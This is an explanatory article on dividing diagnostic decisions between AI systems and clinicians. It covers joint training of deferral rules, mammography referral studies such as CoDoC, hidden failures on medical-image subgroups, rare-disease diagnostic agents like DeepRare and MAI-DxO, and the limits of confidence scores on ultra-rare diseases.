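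Taking the expert's workload into account can change which system is better. The team with B makes 29 errors and needs 950 expert decisions. System A is best used the other way round, with the expert deciding only the 50 hard cases, because A matches the expert on routine ones. That team makes 39 errors. B therefore avoids ten errors but requires 900 more expert decisions, which is worthwhile only if an error is worse than 90 expert decisions.

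### Training in two stages or jointly

In two-stage training, developers first train the system to be as accurate as possible alone. They then keep it fixed and learn the deferral rule. In joint training, they adjust the system and the rule together to reduce the team loss. Wilder and colleagues let q(x) take any value between 0 and 1 during training and minimise

loss( y, q(x) × person's answer + (1 − q(x)) × system's prediction ) + c × q(x)

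When q(x) is close to 1, the system's prediction hardly affects this loss. Training therefore devotes the model's limited capacity to cases the system will decide. The researchers also tried a method based on the value of information. It predicts the person's likely answer and how much that answer would improve the final decision, and asks the person only if the expected improvement exceeds c.

Case frequency still affects what a system learns under joint training. In the toy model with one setting, θ, the system could be perfect on common cases or on rare ones, but not both. Suppose that 1% of cases are rare, that the rule can recognise them, and that the person is always right on common cases. The average team loss is 0.99c if the person handles the common cases and 0.01 × (c + e) if the person handles the rare ones, where e is the person's average loss on rare cases. The team loss is lower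 with a system that specialises in rare cases only if e is more than 98 times c. Otherwise joint training leaves the rare cases to the person, even if the person often gets them wrong.

Wilder and colleagues describe their methods as the first to train a system jointly with a rule for dividing the work. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (Cortes, Mao and colleagues, 2026) traces the approach to research on abstention from 2016.

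### Galaxies and lymph nodes

Wilder and colleagues tested joint training on two sets of recorded human answers. In the first, Galaxy Zoo, volunteers sort images of galaxies into five classes. They used 10,000 images for training and 4,000 for testing, and treated one volunteer's label as the human answer and the consensus of more than 30 volunteers as the truth. The second, CAMELYON16, had 127 slides of lymph nodes from women with a history of breast cancer. A panel of pathologists had read the slides under realistic time pressure, and another pathologist with unlimited time supplied the correct answers.

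For the simplest value-of-information models, joint training cut the total loss, including the penalty for asking the expert, by an average of 39% on the galaxies and 4.5% on the slides. For larger models, the average reduction was about 9% on the galaxies and 0.03% on the slides. The smaller reductions for larger models fit the earlier point about limited capacity.

Joint training helped more when the researchers counted a missed cancer as twice as bad as a false alarm. The average gain for the largest value-of-information model on the slides rose from 0.03% to 1.7%. For models that learn the deferral rule directly, joint training had tied with two-stage training but now reduced the loss by up to 10%. With so few slides, some of the differences between the value-of-information models could be due to chance.

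Joint training also changed where the system made errors. More than 68% of the pathologists' errors fell in a region that contained only 10% of the slides, which the researchers could identify from two features of the image. The model trained in two stages had an error rate of 29% in that region, and the jointly trained model made no errors there. The region contained only about 13 of the 127 slides, so this improvement amounts to roughly four slides. The jointly trained model made more errors in another region, where the pathologists were almost perfect. The overall loss fell by 2%.

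Results were similar on the larger galaxy dataset, where the jointly trained system resembled system B. On one of the less common classes, it made more errors alone than the system trained in two stages, but fewer when it could ask a volunteer.

### When records show only one outcome

These methods need the right answer for every training case. But many decisions are choices between actions, and the records include only the outcome of the action someone took. A lender knows whether a loan made money at the interest rate it charged, but not what a lower rate would have earned.

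*Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues, 2023) extends joint training to this situation. The method weights each recorded outcome by the probability that the new system would take the recorded action, divided by the probability that people took it. If the system would choose an action 90% of the time and people chose it 30% of the time, each outcome recorded for that action counts three times.

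In one test, five people had labelled passages from biomedical journals. On about 300 test passages, the jointly trained team and people alone both scored 250.3 points when human decisions carried no penalty. When each human decision carried a 0.1-point penalty, the team scored 239.7, the system alone 231.2 and people alone 220.3. The team's advantage therefore came from asking people for fewer decisions. A version that also chose which person to ask scored 270.4 without the penalty. But the best of the five people was right 93% of the time, so always asking that person would have scored about 279.

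The method has a particular problem with rare cases. If people always take the same action in a certain situation, the records contain no evidence about the alternatives. Gao and colleagues suggest assuming that the untried action would have been worse, and they prove that the resulting bias is no larger than the bias in the people's own decisions. The assumption often holds. In a set of labelled photographs, the most predictable human answers were right 99.95% of the time. But when a rare illness resembles a common one, doctors may consistently give the usual treatment for the common illness, and the system would then learn to repeat the error.

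They also propose a detector that compares each new case with the training data and sends unfamiliar ones to a person, because neither the system nor the deferral rule is reliable on them. It improved results in a simulation where new cases differed from old ones, but the simulated person followed a fixed rule that worked equally well no matter how unusual the training data were. The doctors in the antibiotic case had probably never seen the reaction either, so sending them an unfamiliar case would not have been enough.

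### Few expert labels and rarely needed specialists

A deferral rule needs evidence of how accurate the expert is on each kind of case, and there is little for rare kinds. Suppose the expert's records in the 1,000-case example include 20 hard cases, 12 of them correct. The 95% confidence interval for the expert's accuracy on hard cases is about 36% to 81%, which is too wide to show that system B, with 80% accuracy, would do better.

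*Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) tries to fill the gap by predicting how each expert would have answered cases that the expert never saw, then training the deferral rule on those predictions. In its most extreme test, the method had only 20 past decisions per expert, two for each of ten kinds of image, and performed almost as well as a rule trained on complete records. But all ten experts were simulated, each always right on certain kinds of image and always wrong on the others. Two examples of each kind can reveal a pattern that sharp, but would reveal much less about a radiologist who misses 30% of cancers.

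*Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) presents a method that reduces the cost of collecting new records. For each training case, the method chooses which expert to consult and with what probability, and it consults at most one. The resulting systems were about as accurate as those trained with every expert's answer on every case.

Cortes and colleagues address the problem of specialists who are seldom the right choice. Suppose a generalist is the best person for 99% of cases and a specialist for the other 1%. A rule that always picks the generalist is right 99% of the time, so learning the exceptions improves accuracy very little in training. Giving rare diseases more weight may not solve this, because the cases that need the specialist need not share a diagnosis. Cortes and colleagues set a separate margin for each expert, which is the amount by which that expert's score should exceed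 the next best. Their method outperformed earlier two-stage training on image classification and on choosing between language models of different sizes. The experts in these tests were all models, so the method has not been shown to find the right human specialist.

### Deferral and advice

Deferral gives each case to one decision-maker, whereas a person who receives advice always decides and may misuse it.

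A system trained for deferral can give poor advice. System B gets 57 routine cases wrong, three times as many as the expert. Under deferral those errors don't matter, because the expert decides the routine cases. If B gave advice on every case, an expert who followed it on one routine case in four would lose nearly all the benefit. An expert who noticed B's mistakes on easy cases might also stop trusting it on hard ones. Gao and colleagues cite research by Bansal and colleagues showing that people advised by the most accurate classifier do not always make the best decisions.

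*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, a study of liver scarring, identifies the risk of biasing radiologists as one problem with showing them AI results directly. In the study, radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, the advanced stage, while the deep learning model was better at diagnosing early scarring. The researchers trained a separate decision model to combine the two, which reduced the number of scans that needed a radiologist's assessment by 74% to 92%.

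### Referral simulated on German mammograms

Researchers can simulate deferral on old cases for which they have both the expert's decision and the true outcome. They run the system on each case, apply the deferral rule, and use the recorded decision wherever the rule chooses the expert.

*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) used 1,193,197 examinations from eight sites in the German screening programme to study how to divide decisions between an AI system and radiologists. The system scored each examination. It reported those below a lower threshold as normal, and a "safety net" marked those above an upper threshold as suspicious. For the rest, the radiologist's recorded decision counted.

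They set the thresholds on separate data and then tested the approach at two sites that had contributed no training data. The test included 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations, weighted to match the screening population. The last column gives the share of examinations that the system correctly reported as normal without a radiologist.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correctly reported as normal |
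|---|---|---|---|
| **Radiologist alone** | 87.2% | 93.4% | none |
| **AI alone** | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| **Referral, main setting** | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| **Referral, highest specificity** | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| **Referral, highest sensitivity** | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

The AI system alone was less accurate than the radiologists on both measures, but in the main setting the combination was more accurate than the radiologists on both. The system did better than the radiologists on examinations where its score was extreme, and the radiologists made up for its weakness on the rest. With the combination, sensitivity did not fall significantly in any subgroup the researchers examined, including different lesion sizes and breast densities, whereas with the AI system alone it fell in several.

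The simulation's baseline is a single radiologist, but two radiologists read every mammogram in the German programme. The test also included only cancers that the programme had detected, so the extra cancers that the safety net caught were ones that one radiologist had missed and the other had found. The simulation cannot show how well referral would work for cancers that both had missed, and the system might classify some of those as normal with high confidence. Vara, a company whose staff helped develop the system, funded the study and helped prepare the paper.

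### A deferral rule for systems that developers cannot change

Hospitals often can't retrain a commercial system, which rules out joint training. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues designed a rule, CoDoC, that needs only the system's confidence score (*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, 2022; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023).

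CoDoC learns from past cases for which it has the score, the clinician's opinion and the correct diagnosis. For each score, it estimates how often the clinician and the system are right, separately for patients with and without the disease. It combines the estimates for the two groups using a weight that reflects the relative importance of sensitivity and specificity, and defers to the clinician at scores where the combined estimate favours the clinician. It also smooths the estimates across neighbouring scores, because otherwise many different thresholds can fit a small dataset equally well and then perform differently on new patients. Smoothing made little difference on large datasets but helped on an American one with only 26 cancers available for tuning.

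The main test used the mammograms of 25,856 British women, of whom 414 had a cancer confirmed within 39 months. Unlike the German study, it therefore included cancers that screening had missed. Standard double reading, in which a third reader may settle disagreements, had a sensitivity of 67.6% and a specificity of 96.1%. When CoDoC deferred to that process, sensitivity was 68.3% and specificity was 96.9%, and the average number of human readings per case fell from 2.1 to 0.7. The paper reports 25% fewer false positives, although the rise in specificity corresponds to a reduction of about a fifth.

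In another setting, CoDoC deferred to a single reader on only 15% of cases. The paper describes the result as more accurate than double reading. Specificity was slightly higher, at 96.5%, but sensitivity was lower, at 64.4%, which means about 13 more of the 414 cancers were missed. Sensitivity counted as maintained if the study's statistical tests could rule out a loss of five percentage points. A margin that wide could hide a complete failure on any kind of cancer that makes up less than 5% of the total, which is a strong reason to add case-specific targets.

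CoDoC did adapt to one weakness of the AI system, its lower specificity than the readers for women over 70. It deferred more of these women's cases, although it had no information about age. This recovered much of the lost specificity but did not improve on the readers.

The researchers also applied CoDoC to five commercial systems that use chest X-rays to decide who should have a laboratory test for tuberculosis. They used records from 23,954 people in Dhaka and reserved half for testing. CoDoC raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points for three systems but did not improve the two best. To find out whether a better rule could have helped, the researchers allowed up to ten separate ranges of scores for deferral and trained the rule on the test data itself. Even then, the rule barely improved on the two best systems.

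That result shows that any rule based only on the score is limited, because it treats all cases with the same score alike. If an X-ray with an unusual form of disease gets the same score as thousands of healthy ones, the rule will defer either all of them or none, even if a radiologist would recognise the disease immediately.

### What recorded decisions leave out

Leibig and colleagues assumed radiologists would accept every report of a normal mammogram and every warning from the safety net. Dvijotham and colleagues assumed clinicians and the AI system would interpret images independently. Google funded their study, and Google DeepMind (2023) described CoDoC as exploring collaboration in "hypothetical medical settings".

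The main problem is that people may behave differently once a deferral rule is in place. A radiologist who knows that the system has already removed the clearly normal mammograms may become more suspicious of the rest, or may look less carefully, counting on the system to catch mistakes. Under Leibig and colleagues' proposal, the radiologist would not see the AI's assessment at first, and a warning would appear only after the radiologist had judged a mammogram to be normal and only if the AI had rated it suspicious. But the radiologist would still know that the system had not cleared the case.

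The mix of cases would change too. In the main setting, the thresholds were meant to send radiologists a little over a third of the examinations, containing about 97% of the cancers. Cancers would then be about 2.6 times as common among the mammograms radiologists read. In Evans and colleagues' study, radiologists missed fewer cancers after a much larger rise in frequency. Decisions recorded in ordinary screening may therefore not predict what radiologists would do with the referred cases, where sensitivity and false alarms might both increase.

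If experts do change, the deferral rule becomes outdated, because it was trained on their earlier strengths and weaknesses. Developers would need to collect new decisions and retrain it. Such changes can be measured in experiments that route cases to live raters, and in studies of screening programmes that already use AI, such as the German programme in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*.

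## Tests of models on recorded rare cases

Researchers can also run a system on recorded cases without involving an expert, and score each kind of case separately. This is simple if the records name the kind of case, but the labels are often broad. A "lung cancer" label, for example, covers solid and partly solid tumours, in the centre of the lung or near its edge.

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, studied what such labels can hide. Hidden stratification means that a dataset contains unlabelled subgroups, so a good overall score can conceal poor performance on some of them. Until someone finds a subgroup, developers can't set a performance target for it or give it more weight in training.

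### Three ways to find hidden subgroups

The first method is schema completion, in which an expert lists the subgroups in advance and labels the test cases accordingly. The much larger training set needs no new labels. But the method finds only subgroups the expert thought of, and a new disease or treatment can make the list out of date.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a system that detects hip fractures on X-rays. The system had an AUC of 0.994 and found 98.1% of 643 fractures. A radiologist then labelled each fracture by its position and appearance. Sensitivity was 90.0% for subtle fractures and 91.1% for cervical fractures, which run through the neck of the thigh bone. Cervical fractures made up 13% of the total but about seven of the 12 that the system missed. Rarity alone doesn't explain this, because the system missed only about one of the 29 fractures at the least common site.

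Of the subgroups studied in a set of limb X-rays, the system did best on an uncommon one and worst on the most common. Its AUC for telling normal from abnormal images was 0.91 overall, 0.98 for images that showed metal hardware, and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. Hardware is easy to see, but the signs of joint disease can be subtle, and the original labels marked only 60% of the joint disease images as abnormal. The researchers suspect that radiologists often leave out findings that make little difference to the patient.

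The second method is error auditing, in which an expert looks through the system's mistakes for a pattern. Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, did this for a model trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. One of its tasks was to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung caused by air leaking into the chest. Doctors usually treat it by inserting a drain, which is easy to see on an X-ray. Many of the cases the model missed had no drain.

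He then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set by whether the patient had a drain, and 80% did. The model's AUC was 0.94 for those cases and 0.77 for the rest. When it flagged an X-ray, it was right 90% of the time if there was a drain and 60% of the time if there was not. Patients with a drain are already receiving treatment, whereas an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal. A program that recognised only drains would find 80 of every 100 collapsed lungs but miss all 20 untreated ones.

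The researchers report an overall AUC of 0.87 for pneumothorax. If they compared both subgroups with the same X-rays of patients without pneumothorax, the overall AUC should be the weighted average of the two subgroups' AUCs, about 0.91. They do not explain the discrepancy, but the gap between the subgroups is large either way.

Auditing works only if the mistakes form a visible pattern. A dangerous subgroup that appears twice among hundreds of errors is easy to overlook.

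The third method is clustering, in which an algorithm groups cases that are similar in the model's internal representation. A person then examines the clusters with the most errors. For pneumothorax, 84% of the images in a low-error cluster showed drains, compared with 17% in a high-error cluster, so clustering would have pointed to the problem even if no expert had suspected it. Clustering did not usefully separate the subgroups of limb X-rays. The researchers also considered only clusters of more than 100 images, so they could not have found a very rare kind of case.

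They put the differences in performance at up to 20% on clinically important subgroups, but don't say which measure this refers to. The figure shows how large a hidden gap can be, but three datasets are too few to show how common such gaps are. Sohoni and colleagues later used similar clusters for training, with the mixed results described earlier.

### When the metadata are missing

Hospitals may be unable to check even familiar subgroups, because images often arrive without the patient's age, the type of camera or a rating of image quality. *Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents CAPRA, a method that estimates this missing information from the image itself.

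CAPRA needs a small set of images for which the facts are known. Separate models first estimate each fact for every image, such as the patient's age band. CAPRA then uses the small set to correct the estimates:

corrected probability = (1 − λ) × model's adjusted probability + λ × observed share

The observed share is the fraction of cases in the small set with this kind of prediction that turned out to belong to the group. The number λ sets how much weight this share has in the corrected probability. Suppose a model gives a 90% probability that an image is of poor quality, but only 70% of the images it classifies as poor really are. With λ at 0.5, the corrected probability is 80%. CAPRA then measures the diagnostic system's errors in each estimated group. It gives most weight to groupings that it can estimate reliably and that show large differences in performance.

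Li and colleagues tested CAPRA on photographs of the retina, photographs of skin lesions and chest X-rays. They compared its groups with the true groups for the fact most closely linked to errors. The groups agreed for 83.3% of the retinal images and 81.7% of the skin images, compared with 37.6% and 29.1% for clustering by appearance alone. On the chest X-rays, agreement was 70.5%, slightly worse than the 72.2% for clustering. On the retinal images, most of the benefit came from having the true facts for 2% to 5% of the data.

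CAPRA was less accurate at measuring the size of the performance gap between subgroups. With the true labels, the gap was 4.9 percentage points on the retinal images, 33.4 on the skin images and 6.3 on the chest X-rays. With CAPRA's groups, it was 19.0, 10.8 and 22.5 points. An auditor using CAPRA would have overestimated the gap on the retinal images and chest X-rays and seriously underestimated it on the skin images.

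The estimated groups can also guide training. Li and colleagues added them to five training methods on each of the three datasets, and accuracy in the worst group rose in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The best worst-group accuracy on the skin images was only 49.4%.

CAPRA extends schema completion to images without records, but someone still has to name the groupings in advance. It also excludes groups with too few examples to measure. It can therefore show that a system fails on older patients or blurred photographs, but is unlikely to detect failure on a disease with only three examples.

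### Looking up a rare disease

A model can learn little from three recorded cases of a disease, even after someone notices the failure. The system could instead search for information when it makes the diagnosis, because a single published case report may then be enough.

*End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025) provides some evidence for this approach. Further training on solved diagnoses made language models more accurate on familiar data but often less accurate on patients from an outside rare-disease collection. The researchers suspect that the models had memorised links between particular symptoms and diseases. A model trained to search for similar confirmed cases did better on rare diseases than two general-purpose language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1.

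DeepRare, which Zhao and colleagues published in *Nature* in February 2026, also relies on searching. Its input can be a written description of the patient, a list of standardised symptom terms or genetic data. A language model directs searches of medical literature and earlier cases, proposes possible diagnoses, and then looks for evidence for and against each one. If it rejects them all, it gathers more information and tries again. It produces a ranked list of diseases with references. DeepRare covers 3,134 diseases, according to *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), a paper on a competing system.

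Zhao and colleagues tested DeepRare on 6,401 cases and also compared it with five rare-disease specialists on 163 hard cases. DeepRare's first answer was right in 64.4% of the hard cases, compared with 54.6% for the specialists, a difference of about 16 cases. The sampling error in DeepRare's figure is about seven percentage points in either direction, so the size of its lead is uncertain. Its first answer was wrong in 58 of the 163 cases, and a doctor would need some way to recognise them.

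The references could help with that. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* reports that ten specialists checked the references for 180 randomly chosen cases, with three specialists on each case, and gave them an average accuracy score of 95.4%. But a diagnosis can be wrong even when its references are genuine. The paper's own system sets out the evidence for choosing between two similar diseases. A doctor who has already narrowed the possibilities to two may find this more useful than a ranking of thousands.

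### Diagnosis one question at a time

Someone has to ask the right questions and order the right tests to produce a list of symptoms like the one DeepRare can start from. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) presents a test that includes this work. The test uses 304 diagnostic puzzles that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025.

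Each case starts with two or three sentences about the patient. The doctor or system being tested can ask questions, order tests or commit to a final diagnosis. A language model with access to the full case acts as a gatekeeper and releases only the findings specifically requested. If the published case lacks the result of a requested test, the gatekeeper invents one that fits the case, because answering "not available" would hint that the test was irrelevant. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies and found eight potentially problematic, but none that gave away the diagnosis. Another language model marks the final answer, which counts as correct if it would lead to largely the same treatment as the true diagnosis.

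Microsoft's system, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), prompts a single language model to play five roles:

- one keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest diagnoses
- one chooses up to three tests that would best distinguish between them
- one looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis
- one looks for cheaper tests that would give the same information
- one checks that the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent

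The third role is meant to prevent anchoring, or sticking to an early impression despite later evidence. DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) describes a case from the published study in which a patient had repeated falls, weak legs, bruising, bleeding gums and tooth loss. OpenAI's GPT-5 on its own focused on nerve disease and ordered tests that didn't find the cause. MAI-DxO linked the bleeding gums and tooth loss to the patient's earlier stomach-bypass surgery and lack of fruit. It ordered a vitamin C test, which confirmed scurvy.

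Nori and colleagues describe a similar case of a hospital patient who had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model focused on antibiotic poisoning and ordered tests and visits costing $3,431 before giving a wrong diagnosis. MAI-DxO's questions included one about hand sanitiser, and it reached the correct diagnosis for $795. As with the acne prescription in the antibiotic case, the answer depended on an ordinary fact about the patient.

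For comparison, Nori and colleagues recruited 21 American and British generalist physicians, 17 of them in primary care, with a median of 12 years' experience. They worked on the 56 most recent cases and spent about 12 minutes on each. The researchers told them not to use search engines, language models or any other outside resources, because the published answers were easy to find online. The physicians were right in 19.9% of cases on average, and the best in 41%. MAI-DxO, using o3, was right in 79.9% of the 304 cases at a lower average cost than the physicians, or in 85.5% at a higher average cost.

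The peer-reviewed version appeared in *Science* on 22 October 2026 with a fairer comparison. Mediafax's *Microsoft a dezvoltat un AI care pune diagnostice pas cu pas* reports that some doctors could now use textbooks and online resources. Those doctors were right in 36.1% of the journal cases, compared with about 22% for doctors without these resources. MAI-DxO, now using GPT-5, was right in 83.2%, according to the abstract quoted in *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026). The "up to 4 times" in that headline compares the system with doctors who had no reference materials. It was about 2.3 times as accurate as doctors who had them.

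The new version also includes 325 patients who were admitted to hospital through an emergency department. MAI-DxO was right in 80.3% of these cases and the doctors in 46.8%.

Most of the accuracy comes from the underlying language model. The table combines figures for GPT-5 from UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* with figures for a later model, GPT-5.5, from Inc. Russia.

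| | Journal cases, model alone | Journal cases, with MAI-DxO | Emergency cases, model alone | Emergency cases, with MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5** | 78.9% | 83.2% | about 80% | 80.3% |
| **GPT-5.5** | 72% | almost 87% | about 85% | about 85% |

The five roles added between 4 and 15 percentage points on the journal puzzles but almost nothing on the emergency cases. They helped weaker models more. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model from Google, rose from 46.4% to nearly 69% on the puzzles. With GPT-5, the roles also cut the estimated cost of a journal case from $8,400 to about $5,400.

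Without the added roles, GPT-5.5 did better than GPT-5 on the emergency cases but worse on the puzzles. A hospital that compared the two models only on emergency patients would have chosen the one that did worse on unusual diseases.

### Limits of solved cases

A language model's training data may include the test cases and their answers. Nori and colleagues checked for this by keeping the 56 newest cases separate. Most of these appeared after the models' training data ended, and the models did at least as well on them as on the older cases, so memorisation is an unlikely explanation for the 2025 results. The check may not work for later models. GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, after the journal had published all 304 cases, so its training data could include any of them. Systems that search the internet may also find the published report of the case they are trying to solve.

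Journal puzzles are also a poor sample of patients. Editors choose them because they are difficult and instructive, so anyone who knows this has reason to suspect something unusual. None of their patients was healthy or had a harmless condition, so Nori and colleagues could not measure false alarms. The emergency cases are more ordinary, but every patient was ill enough to be admitted.

False alarms could outnumber correct suggestions in everyday use. Suppose 10 of 100,000 patients have scurvy, and a system suggests it for eight of them but also for 1% of everyone else. Doctors would then see about 1,000 wrong suggestions and eight correct ones.

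Naming a difficult disease is also only part of a doctor's work. David Reich, chief clinical officer of the Mount Sinai Health System in New York, said about a different diagnostic study that outcomes in ordinary practice are subtler and more varied than a single final diagnosis (Michigan Public, *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing*, 2026).

To study patients whose disease nobody has identified, researchers have to reanalyse unsolved records instead.

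The choice of doctors also affects the comparison. Generalists would normally refer many of the journal cases to a specialist or discuss them with colleagues, and the Microsoft studies allowed neither. DeepRare outperformed specialists by about 10 percentage points, while MAI-DxO outperformed generalists with reference materials by 47. These leads are not directly comparable because the cases and systems were different, but a specialist is the more relevant standard for a patient who would see one anyway.

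None of these comparisons measures how well a doctor and a system would work together. DeepRare was right in 64.4% of its hard cases and the specialists in 54.6%, but these totals don't show how far their successes overlapped. A team that always chose the better answer would be right in 64.4% of cases if a typical specialist solved only cases that DeepRare also solved, and in 100% if at least one of the two was right in every case. In the second situation, a team that always chose the wrong answer when the two disagreed would be right in only 19%.

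Microsoft plans to study MAI-DxO at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. According to UA.News, patients who agree will use the system alongside their normal care, and researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors' decisions. The study should show how the system performs on a more ordinary mix of patients. It will measure how well doctors work with the system only if they see its recommendations before they decide.

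## Tests of whether confidence scores flag the cases a system gets wrong

DeepRare's first answer was wrong in more than a third of its hard cases, so a doctor who uses such a system needs to know when to doubt it. Most systems produce a score with each answer. Developers can set a threshold so that the system endorses its first answer only when the score is high enough and otherwise abstains. In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on some of the rarest known diseases.

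### The most a confidence score can achieve

A confidence score can only choose among the answers a system already has. Suppose a system's first answer is right for a share p of N patients, and the system endorses its answer for a share c of them. It then endorses cN answers, of which no more than pN can be right. This puts an upper limit on its selective accuracy:

selective accuracy ≤ the smaller of 1 and p/c

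Llama-3.1-8B, the best of the small language models in the study, gave a correct first answer for 4.6% of patients with ultra-rare diseases, or 46 in every 1,000. If developers kept only the 100 answers with the highest confidence scores out of 1,000, at most 46 of them could be correct. Selective accuracy at 10% coverage therefore could not exceed 46%, however well the score was calibrated.

A system that aims for a selective accuracy of 50% at 10% coverage needs an overall accuracy of at least 5%. If it falls short, developers can improve the model, endorse fewer answers or accept more errors. They can also count a case as a success when the right diagnosis is anywhere in the first five. Four of the eight small models in the study could in principle reach the 50% target by that standard, while none could when only the first answer counted.

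Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee success. At 2% to 3% coverage, the limit for Llama-3.1-8B rises to 100%, but only about 11% of its most confident answers were right.

### Accuracy and overconfidence on ultra-rare diseases

The patients came from Phenopacket Store, a collection of 10,374 real cases. Each record lists a patient's findings in standard terms, such as seizures or short stature, and gives the confirmed diagnosis. Jiang and colleagues drew a random sample of 2,000 patients and grouped them by how common their disease is. Of these, 939 had an ultra-rare disease, defined as one that affects fewer than 10 people in a million. The language models received each patient's list of findings and returned five ranked diagnoses, with a stated confidence for each.

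The researchers also tested two programs that compare a patient's findings with stored profiles. They built one themselves, a phenotype retriever ("phenotype" means a patient's observable features). It ranks 8,553 diseases and gives more weight to findings that few diseases share. The other, Exomiser, is a tool that clinicians use. It normally combines findings with genetic data, but here it had only the findings. It ranks genes instead of diseases, so its accuracy is not directly comparable with that of the other systems.

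| | Accuracy, less rare diseases | Accuracy, ultra-rare diseases | Limit on selective accuracy at 10% coverage, ultra-rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Eight small open models** | 7.2% to 40.6% | 0.7% to 4.6% | 7% to 46% |
| **Five medical models** | 35.6% to 46.9% | 3.6% to 7.6% | 36% to 76% |
| **DeepSeek-V4-Pro without reasoning** | 48.2% | 18.6% | 100% |
| **DeepSeek-V4-Pro with reasoning** | 49.5% | 22.4% | 100% |
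| **Phenotype retriever** | 31.4% | 25.6% | 100% |
| **Exomiser** | 21.2% | 13.3% | 100% |

Most of the small models, which a hospital could run on its own computers, were about 9 to 25 times as accurate on less rare diseases as on ultra-rare ones. Part of this gap comes from a few well-known diseases. Neurofibromatosis type 1 alone accounts for over a third of the less rare cases in the collection. When every disease is weighted equally, the ratio is between 2 and 6.

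The benefit of reasoning is also smaller than it appears in the table. With reasoning on, DeepSeek-V4-Pro returned usable answers for only 849 of the 939 patients, and the missing cases were harder than average. For the 849 patients with answers from both versions, reasoning added 1.9 percentage points.

The retriever's accuracy is the least certain. For 61% of the ultra-rare cases, the article that described the patient was also a source for the disease's profile, so the program was partly matching patients with their own case descriptions. Its accuracy fell from 49.4% to 25.6% when the researchers removed findings that rested on that article alone, and to 5.2% when they removed every finding the article supported, although the stricter removal probably discards real knowledge too. The retriever was right on 23.0% of 243 ultra-rare cases from three independent collections, but its accuracy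 ranged from 0% to 53.8% between collections.

The language models' stated confidence did not drop enough to match their lower accuracy on rarer diseases. For Qwen2.5-VL-32B, one of the small models, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.42 on less rare diseases and 0.73 on ultra-rare ones. The model was right on only a few percent of the ultra-rare cases, so its stated confidence on them must have averaged roughly 75%. Azhir and colleagues proposed the Rare-Case Calibration Error to expose this kind of failure.

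A badly calibrated confidence score can still rank right answers above wrong ones. Qwen2.5-VL-32B's confidence had an AUC of 0.905 for separating its right answers from its wrong ones on ultra-rare diseases, while Llama-3.1-8B's had an AUC of 0.51, close to chance. But even with perfect ranking, the Qwen model's accuracy could not have exceeded 43% at 10% coverage, meaning on the tenth of patients with the highest confidence scores. Its actual accuracy was 16%, at 16% coverage. Coverage was above 10% because the model gave so many patients the same confidence that no threshold could select only the top tenth.

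DeepSeek-V4-Pro was accurate enough for its confidence to be useful. When every tie in confidence was broken in favour of correct answers, its most confident 10% of answers were right about 76% of the time without reasoning and 79% with it. With ties broken at random, only one of the three DeepSeek configurations in the study still met the 50% target.

### The top score and the gap to the runner-up

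A program that scores a fixed list of diseases offers another signal, the margin between its two highest scores. To see how it differs from the top score, write each disease's score as b + r. The part b is the same for every disease on the list but varies from patient to patient. The part r is specific to the disease. If the leading disease has r₁ and the runner-up has r₂, then

top score = b + r₁

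margin = (b + r₁) − (b + r₂) = r₁ − r₂

The shared part b cancels out of the margin. Whether that helps depends on what b reflects, as three patients with invented scores show.

| | Leading disease | Runner-up | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Patient with many recorded findings** | 60 | 58 | 2 |
| **Patient with few recorded findings** | 25 | 12 | 13 |
| **Patient whose disease is not on the list** | 9 | 3 | 6 |

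The patient with many findings has the highest top score, but only because a long record gives every disease more findings to match. That patient's leading disease scores barely higher than the next one. The patient with few findings has a much clearer leader, which shows in the larger margin between the top two scores. In the retriever, the top score mostly tracked the number of matched findings.

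The third patient's scores are all low, which suggests that no disease on the list fits. The margin doesn't reflect this, and by that measure the third patient appears to have a clearer answer than the first.

Exomiser's results fit the first part of this account. Its leading gene was right in 13.3% of ultra-rare cases overall and in 29.0% of the tenth with the largest margins (95% interval 17.7% to 42.7%). Its top score could not select a useful tenth because 228 patients were tied at the cut-off, and accuracy would have been between 0% and 4.3% depending on how the ties were broken. The margin is therefore the better signal, but the leading gene was still wrong in 71% of the cases with the largest margins, so the margin is useful mainly for deciding which cases to examine first.

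The retriever did better. Across all the ultra-rare cases in the collection, it was right on 45.8% of the tenth with the highest top scores and 81.0% of the tenth with the largest margins. With the strictest removal of shared sources, accuracy on the large-margin tenth fell to 12.3%. The retriever was consistently two to three times as accurate as usual on the cases selected by margin, but its actual level of accuracy remains unknown.

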